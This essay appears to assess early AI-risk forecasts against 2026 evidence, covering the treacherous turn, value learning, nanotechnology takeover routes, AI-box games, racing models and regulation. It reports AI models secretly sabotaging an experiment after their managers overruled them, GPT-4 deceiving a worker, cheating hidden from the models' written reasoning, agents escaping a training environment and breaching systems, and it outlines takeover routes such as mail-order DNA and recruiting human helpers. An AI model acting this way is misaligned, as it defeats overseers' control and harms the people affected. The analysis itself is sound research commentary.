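Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because a treacherous AI would also behave well to avoid getting caught. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in an invented AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini, so they warn against using the results as a ranking. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaves could still have a true misbehaviour rate of about 16 per cent.

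Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that the situation might be a test, and in four of the other eight, which is about the same rate. A model waiting for a safe chance to misbehave should have behaved better when it suspected a test. In the clearest transcript, Gemini also confessed once the project's leader asked direct questions.

So the models of 2026 are bad at scheming in secret, and people have had years of warning that Bostrom's story did not lead them to expect. But reading a model's written reasoning, one way to catch a model that schemes better, is becoming less reliable. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the reasoning of its new model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. The treacherous turn is *open*, because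 no AI has yet been strong enough to gain from one.

### Knowing and caring

A model that can tell that an action is cheating must know something about what people want. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be very difficult to specify human values, meaning to produce something that reliably separates good outcomes from bad ones. He wrote that GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people. He did not claim that MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand humans.

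Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that MIRI had always been talking about the preferences. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had indeed published a 2013 essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

The older texts support both sides. In his chapter for the 2008 book, Yudkowsky asked whether a machine that learned to recognise happiness from human faces would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Such a machine would have the wrong idea of happiness, which fits Barnett's reading, and any leading model could now explain the mistake. The 2007 essay says there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Barnett can take this as a claim about how hard values are to specify, but Yudkowsky later added a note insisting that the essay was about how much one has to make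 an AI want.

Bostrom's 2014 book contains both positions. He described a specification problem: a programmer would have to define happiness in terms that end in "mathematical operators and addresses pointing to the contents of individual memory registers". He also wrote that an AI with the goal of making people happy might understand that its programmers didn't mean electrodes in the brain, but its goal "is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant".

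The passages are consistent if we consider when the AI was supposed to understand human values. Bostrom expected a seed AI to be too simple to grasp them while its programmers could still change its goals, and too powerful to correct by the time it did. Yudkowsky is right that the finished superintelligence was always expected to know what people meant. But Barnett is also right that something important changed, because language models learned what people mean while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain them.

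The evidence is mixed on whether that knowledge helps make a model care. AISI observed models reasoning about whether an action would be cheating and then taking it anyway, which supports Yudkowsky. Kutasov and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs across three kinds of invented temptation. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

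They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These worked as well as the earlier examples with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on a broader set of audits. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude revise each answer to fit its written constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. They had used a model's understanding of an ordinary English description of good conduct to change a model's conduct. Few people writing in 2008 would have thought this possible before the specification problem was solved.

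It did not eliminate the problem. The system Anthropic used at the time to score answers was unreliable in these situations, and choosing examples by its scores worked worse than the simplest method. The experiments also used older models and measured only behavior. Nobody yet knows whether a model that behaves well in this way cares about people or just has a good habit.

Early writers were right that nobody could write out human values by hand, and right to warn that knowing what people want is not the same as wanting it. They were wrong to assume that understanding would come too late to be useful.

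### One goal or many habits?

Most of these predictions assumed a mind that scores every outcome against one explicit goal and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Such a mind would cheat whenever it saw that cheating would raise its expected score. The models in Gray Swan's table cheat in some runs and not in others. A change of name or a sterner instruction alters how a model behaves, and safety training in conversation may not carry over to work with tools. The single-goal maximiser *failed* as a description of the models of 2026. A trained model looks more like a large collection of tendencies, and the situation determines which ones appear.

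Yudkowsky argued that more capable systems would come to resemble maximisers anyway. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it will pay a penny for each swap and end up with what it started with, three pence poorer. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Since inconsistent agents waste resources, the argument runs, a powerful AI will be consistent and will therefore act like a maximiser. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on his forecasting record, notes that he put a coherence argument of this kind at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk.

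Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that the conclusion is nearly empty. Take any behaviour at all, such as a robot that does nothing but twitch, and define u over the whole history of what happens:

u(history) = 1 if the robot twitched at every step, and 0 otherwise

The robot maximises u perfectly. It can't lose money through a series of swaps either, because it only wants to twitch. So the theorem alone doesn't imply that an AI will seek power or behave in any other particular way. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued in 2019 that restricting u to states of the world doesn't fix the argument. Real agents can reasonably care about how they reach a state, and they never face exactly the same choice twice, so there is no clear way to show that they are inconsistent.

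The objections remove a reason for thinking that every advanced AI must pursue goals, but they don't show that none will. Shah himself said that people might build goal-directed systems because they are useful. Omohundro's inequality applies to any system that has a goal, even a short-lived one, and can plan well enough to see what would serve it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met both conditions. Developers now train models on longer tasks and reward them for results, which could make future models more like the mind in the early scenarios than today's are, even though no theorem requires it.

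## What happened to the threat from nanotechnology?

However well an AI plans, it runs on computers that people own, and it needs some way to act on the physical world. In the early scenarios, it used molecular nanotechnology. The same writers had first feared nanotechnology because they expected people to invent it before AI and destroy themselves with it.

### The race against nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. If each one takes a time T to copy itself, then after a time t a single machine becomes

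N = 2^(t/T)

Drexler supposed that each machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, so one machine would become 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days, if they never ran short of materials, the machines would outweigh the Earth. People came to call this accident "grey goo". Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) gave the engineering calculations for manipulators that would each perform more than a million operations a second.

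In January 1999, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive", because researchers would naively publish their work and somebody would turn the Earth into grey goo. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay he last updated that year, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". In *The Plan to Singularity*, he gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. He expected AI by about 2020 at the current rate, so he thought nanotechnology would come first unless somebody sped AI up. In case nanotechnology did come first, he suggested designing space stations in advance so that some people would survive a war fought with it.

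He thought war more likely than an accident, and specialists came to agree. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote that nobody would release grey goo by mistake, because a factory that builds things from molecules needs almost none of the abilities a machine would need to operate in the wild, such as finding food and moving around. They were more worried about an arms race. Nuclear weapons need large, visible plants, but someone could smuggle a starter nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum and use it to build bigger ones. A few months' lead might be decisive, which would tempt the leader to strike first.

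In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly by probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Bostrom (2009) still thought nanotechnology might make weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, recorded how common this fear was. They asked people at an Oxford conference that July for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

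| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The typical respondent thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause extinction, and twice as likely to kill a billion people. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt". For example, they left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero.

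Nobody had built an assembler by 2010 or 2020, and nobody has built one since. Much of what companies sell as nanotechnology is ordinary chemistry done at a small scale, such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range left at most a 5 per cent chance that there would still be no assembler. A sceptic who gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance would have done 16 times better by Good's measure.

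The survey's estimates are harder to fault because they run to 2100. If the 25 per cent risk of a million deaths were spread evenly over the period, the chance of such a disaster by the end of 2026 would be only about 5 per cent, so 18 years without one is weak evidence against the estimate.

Supporters of the claim that nanotechnology would become a separate danger before powerful AI arrived were wrong about the dates. How destructive nanotechnology weapons would be remains an open question. People who still worry about such inventions tend to expect them after powerful AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and that this could include new weapons of mass destruction.

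### From protein folding to a nanofactory

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, nanotechnology had become the AI's tool. He asked readers to imagine a civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their effort into getting faster arms. He argued that an AI thinking a million times as fast as a human would be in the same position, so it would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the world on a large scale at something like its own speed.

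Yudkowsky then described one possible route. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, and emails their DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that follows instructions from outside, like a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The instructions could perhaps be sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full nanotechnology. He imagined that this might take about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI.

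Bostrom borrowed the idea in *Superintelligence*. In his takeover story, an AI far cleverer than people secretly builds up its strength before its treacherous turn. He uses the mail-order DNA as an example of how it might do so. When it strikes, it may use nerve gas or tiny robots from nanofactories it has already spread across the globe.

| Step | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predict how a protein folds | Works well for most natural proteins |
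| Design proteins for chosen jobs | Works for many jobs, usually after laboratory tests |
| Order the DNA by post | Routine, though many suppliers screen orders |
| Get somebody to mix the proteins | Easy |
| Make a first assembler that follows instructions | Nobody has done it |
| Use it to build better ones, up to a nanofactory | Nobody has done it |

In 2008 many people thought the first step, predicting a protein's structure, might be the hardest. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures about as accurately as many experiments measure them. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that critics used to ask how he knew even a superintelligence could do this, and that they asked less often after AlphaFold. Programs from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle now design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and in 2025 his team reported working enzymes designed from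 scratch. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

Yudkowsky was right that AI could solve protein folding, but AlphaFold did it by learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, not by reasoning alone. No comparable collection of results exists for machines that build with single atoms. DeepMind also published the method, so defenders have it too.

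Screening is an imperfect barrier because suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software often missed them. After the suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. A part for a new kind of machine might not resemble any known dangerous sequence.

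Finding a helper is easier still. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it.

The sequence fails at the fifth step. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a small artificial molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it took about 36 hours, whereas a ribosome would take a fraction of a second. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built an arm out of folded DNA and steered it with electric fields. This showed that a molecular machine can be controlled from outside, although the arm only moves cargo and doesn't build anything.

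Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a story with so many steps is unlikely. He warned in his chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable, and said that an AI whose path is blocked will choose another. This defends the general idea that a superintelligence would find some fast route, but not the one-week timescale, which depends on the route he described or one equally quick.

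### Can a machine build with atoms?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen atoms around the place where the bond forms. To control them all, Smalley wrote, an assembler would need many fingers, and since the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger wouldn't readily come off.

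Drexler and Smalley debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that handle individual atoms. He compared his approach to a ribosome, which builds proteins by holding whole molecules in the right position to react. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his machines would work without water, using stiff arms in place of enzymes. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry really works.

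*grey goo is unlikely*, a sceptical blog post, mentions the complaint that Smalley attacked an unworkable design he had made up himself. Its own objections don't depend on his argument about fingers. A tiny machine can't shape material by melting it, as most 3D printers do, because a large temperature difference can't last over such a short distance. One built from rare elements would also run out of them, much as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

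Drexler was right about fingers, since the ribosomes in every living cell assemble proteins without them. Smalley's harder question was whether positioning works for materials that life doesn't make, and only experiments can settle that. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing and wrote, in a passage quoted in *K. Eric Drexler*, that the speed, error rates and efficiency it could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations.

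Heat explains why Drexler wanted diamond. Everything at room temperature jiggles, and the tip of an arm with stiffness k strays from its position by about

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times floppier strays by 0.2 nanometres and can easily put an atom in the wrong place. Biology copes by letting molecules collide until the right ones meet, then repairing the mistakes.

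The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough for a desk, that would turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist titotal traced what became of the Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and planned to sell nanofactories by 2030. Its published papers were all theoretical. One of them simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraw. Pulling the tool away took less energy if the atoms came with it than if they stayed on the surface, and even the better of two designs failed in four out of five simulations. A later paper by the Collaboration reported that the tool worked every time, but titotal doubted this result.

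Only one experimental team took part, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had joined after debating a supporter of the idea. The team gave up on diamond after ten months because it couldn't image the surface clearly enough to tell whether an atom had landed. It then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

Other groups have had more success with a probe microscope, which has a tip sharp enough to touch single atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. In 2003, a Japanese team removed single atoms from a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical force alone. In 2016, researchers at Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported in 2025 that a molecule fixed to a surface could repeatedly pull single hydrogen atoms off a microscope's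 tip. Removing hydrogen on demand was one of the first operations on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, so the field is still active.

Moving atoms with a probe microscope is still a very long way from running a factory. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used a probe to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure". A piece of diamond with the mass of a bacterium contains about 50 billion atoms. At one atom a second, a microscope would take some 1,600 years to build it. The arms Drexler proposed, which nobody has built, would take 14 hours at a million operations a second.

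Yudkowsky had revived the subject by writing that an AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have coined in 2021. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the estimate should instead be based on what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, with people acting as their hands. He gave about a 50 per cent chance to some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and about 5 per cent to one made of diamond-like material. titotal thought experiments would still limit the pace, because the AIs would either have to wait for human laboratories or need someone to build robotic ones.

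Both acknowledged that they were guessing. But they agreed on more than their argument suggests, since titotal was also over 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. Secrecy strengthens titotal's point, because an AI in Bostrom's covert phase would have to run thousands of failed experiments without anyone asking about them. Yudkowsky wrote in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build with diamond.

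On LessWrong, readers of the essay argued about whether any of this affects the danger from AI. One reader imagined that Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and then, after an engineer shows that they won't, says it will hit a sandbar. She may be right, the reader wrote, but her listeners should be a little less worried than before. Another reader answered that Alice's real theory was sabotage, and the boilers were only an example. The first reader has the better case. If someone gives an AI a 60 per cent chance of winning through nanotechnology and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of winning some other way, the total is 80 per cent. Without nanotechnology it is 50 per cent. The size of the drop depends on how likely the other ways are to work.

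### What else could give an AI physical power?

In the early scenarios, nanotechnology let an AI defeat people and then manage without them. An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would lose its electricity soon after, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. Current risk assessments divide these two roles among less exotic technologies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself, but not nanotechnology.

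Engineered pathogens are the closest substitute for the first job, since pathogens copy themselves and already exist in nature. An AI that wanted to use one would need either a laboratory or people to work in it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

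That is somewhat reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. But the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a useful effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and a later pooled estimate put its advantage on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. Models have improved much since then. The trial also did not study skilled biologists, whom a superintelligence could hire.

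A pandemic would be slower than Yudkowsky's nanomachines and easier to resist. Covid-19 took months to spread around the world, and people could stay at home, filter the air and develop vaccines. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a worse possible threat, mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so they could spread almost unchecked. Mirror bacteria are the nearest thing to grey goo that biologists now take seriously. The scientists thought making them would take at least a decade and a large investment, and they asked researchers not to try.

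Cyberattacks are much faster, because an AI needs no new science to break into a computer. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face during a test. But the damage is usually easier to undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. By the company's count, 97 per cent of the affected systems were working again within a week, largely because technicians restarted them by hand. An attack that wrecked the large transformers in a power grid would last longer, since replacements can take years to arrive, but it would also cut off the AI's own power. A cyberattack can give an AI money, secrets and control of other machines, but the AI would still need another way to build things.

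Robots could do the second job, if there were enough good ones. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, most of them fixed machines that repeat a few movements. Even if each robot could replace one worker, the number of robots would have to double nearly ten times to match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. That would take nearly ten years at one doubling a year, while Drexler's replicators would double ten times in under three hours.

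Until nanotechnology exists, people could do the work that early scenarios assigned to it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that AI would not need superintelligence or exotic inventions to defeat humanity. Hundreds of millions of copies, each about as capable as a skilled person, could earn money, recruit human allies and set up somewhere safe from interference. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a likely order of events: AI first directs human workers, then robots that build more robots, and only later uses nanotechnology. Most of the early stages would look profitable, so people might help without being deceived.

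In the newer takeover stories, the AI relies on people until it no longer needs them. In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI spends more than two years getting governments to build it a robot economy before it releases biological weapons in 2030. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI spreads a disease that causes cancers, and people give it more computers and authority so that it can find treatments. It keeps them alive while it still needs their labour.

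These routes take months or years instead of a week, and they leave visible signs such as laboratory orders, stolen money and factories, so someone who is looking has a better chance of stopping them. But unlike nanotechnology, they rely mostly on things that already exist. The extra time also helps only if people object soon enough, which is doubtful when the visible part of the plan is a profitable robot factory.

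The claim that a superintelligence would use nanotechnology to gain power within days is *open*, because no superintelligence exists to test it. AI has made the early steps of Yudkowsky's pathway much easier than they were in 2008, but the step from proteins to a general assembler looks about as hard as it did then. The broader argument has survived the doubts about nanotechnology, but with a much slower timeline, because on the routes that now look most plausible, an AI would take years to stop depending on human workers.

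## Did companies, governments and the public behave as expected?

Companies, voters and governments have time to intervene while an AI still depends on human workers. In the early scenarios they had little role, because a few careful people would build the first superintelligence in private and everyone else would find out too late to intervene. Many list members expected the builders to keep it sealed off.

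### The small, trusted project

In 2008, Yudkowsky sorted strategies for making AI safe by how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if any group refuses. A majoritarian strategy, such as passing a law, needs a movement, luck and years of work. A local strategy needs one team with enough talent and money. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is easier than changing world politics.

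The money turned out to be available, as Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every day. But a project that expensive has investors, suppliers and customers, so it can't work unnoticed.

Some people who took the warnings seriously went on to run leading projects. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2015, after Google had bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first big funding round. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

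In the 2011 call that Karnofsky and Tallinn edited, Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the actions people associate with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". That worry now also applies to his own company. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* has mixed feelings about the publicity given to the warnings about AI, which probably brought advanced AI closer but also helped build the field of alignment research. Cheap hardware and plentiful data would probably have drawn large companies into deep learning anyway, so the warnings may have had more effect on who led the race than on whether it happened.

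The plan also called for secrecy. Researchers instead developed deep learning in the open, and companies became guarded only once it was worth a lot of money. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic gave a similar reason for cutting material from METR's assessment, though METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute.

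The forecast that a small, secret project would lead AI development was wrong. The companies that lead it are huge and famous, and they keep secrets mainly from each other.

### The sealed box

A common proposal was to run the AI on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers. In 2000 Dan, a member of the Extropians list, doubted that a liberal democracy could keep an AI locked up forever while it begged for a little access, perhaps "just a web browser". He added that an AI with no channel at all would be a "giant space heater", because nobody could use it.

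Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that an AI cleverer than people could talk its way out through text alone. In March 2002 he played the AI in a private chat with Nathan Russell, an SL4 member who played the gatekeeper. In July he played against David McFadzean. Each chat had to last at least two hours, and if Yudkowsky failed to get out, he would pay Russell $10 or McFadzean $20. Both men let him out. He reported the outcomes on SL4. He also reported them to the Extropians in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which offered rules for future games.

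Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player can't offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has supplied one. Neither side may reveal what the other said, so that nobody can read the winning argument and claim it wouldn't have worked on them. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

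Yudkowsky later played three more games and lost two, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. His total of three wins in five is compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 95 per cent, and a volunteer in a chat room risks much less than someone guarding a real superintelligence. But he came to accept only opponents who said they couldn't imagine any AI persuading them, and one win is enough to show that such confidence can be misplaced.

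Developers have made little use of a human gatekeeper to keep AI isolated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began giving it access to the web four months later. More than a billion people now use AI, and many let agents read their email or run programs on their computers. Developers provide this access because customers pay for it, so no AI had to argue for it.

The assumption that developers would keep advanced AI isolated *failed*, though the people on the lists arguably meant superintelligence, which nobody has yet released. Developers do isolate models during some training and tests, but models have escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment. Yudkowsky's warning that a box wouldn't contain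 an AI has *held in part*, since the agents in the Hugging Face case got out by hacking, while he had expected persuasion.

### Why careful teams might race

Careful people may not be able to stay careful if they have rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

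Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

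with s never above 1. Once teams have begun to cut corners, doubling their number halves their safety.

The model also gives results for teams that know more. Let μ be 2, so that the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
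|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. One exception is that if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

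By this arithmetic, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic increased the risk, since each new company added a team. Going from two teams to three raises the risk in the top row from 0 to 33 per cent. The founders hoped to change the other terms. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise would bring e close to zero. So far the leading companies have kept competing.

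*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the model, safety only slows a company down. Amodei claims that some safety practices also attract good staff, which makes up for the lost time. That is plausible for practices that take little time, but the evidence is his own account, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He recently gave an example of one that took longer, saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very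 substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

The warning about rivals knowing each other's strength is harder to apply. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Jakub Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The model gives him some support, because when five fierce rivals already know their own strength, showing them each other's adds less than one percentage point to the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

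The model simplifies a lot by assuming one winner and one launch. Real companies release a system, see what goes wrong and try again. Its basic prediction has *held in part*. Developers now say openly that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, but some have accepted that disadvantage.

### Was there a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued that no event would make it socially safe to act on the prospect of human-level AI, in the way a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave a room. It drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that smoke is better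 evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people hesitate to react to it because they don't want to look foolish. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his forecast that people who can't act without an alarm will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

People have reacted earlier than expected. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the Hugging Face attack and AI's much faster progress since about the summer had convinced him that AI development must slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Landymore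 (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that several major technology outages and a run of hacks, some only suspected of involving AI, had made such warnings seem more urgent.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. He argues that researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, and that studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2011 Karnofsky had likewise told Tallinn that designing safety tools early was like designing Facebook before the internet. Yudkowsky's essay was partly an answer to such reasoning. Judging by the fate of the proof programme, Karnofsky and Amodei seem to have been right about much of the technical work. Their case is weaker on politics, because laws and treaties take years to negotiate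 and don't require a dangerous model to experiment on.

Governments have not always learned of warning signs promptly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The direct effects were minor, but an agent able to do serious harm would have had three months to act before the government knew about the breach.

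The claim that there would be no warning *failed*. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no warning would be enough to make people act in time, is *open*. In his example, people in a room filling with smoke kept quiet because they were afraid of looking foolish. Most leading developers now admit there is a danger, but each is afraid of being the only one to stop. Whether developers get only one attempt is also *open*. They have had many attempts with systems they could retrain, but the early writers meant the first system that nobody could correct.

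### What can governments enforce?

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine such developers since August 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models of 2026 below that figure, so many of them may fall outside the definition. Neither law limits how capable a model may be.

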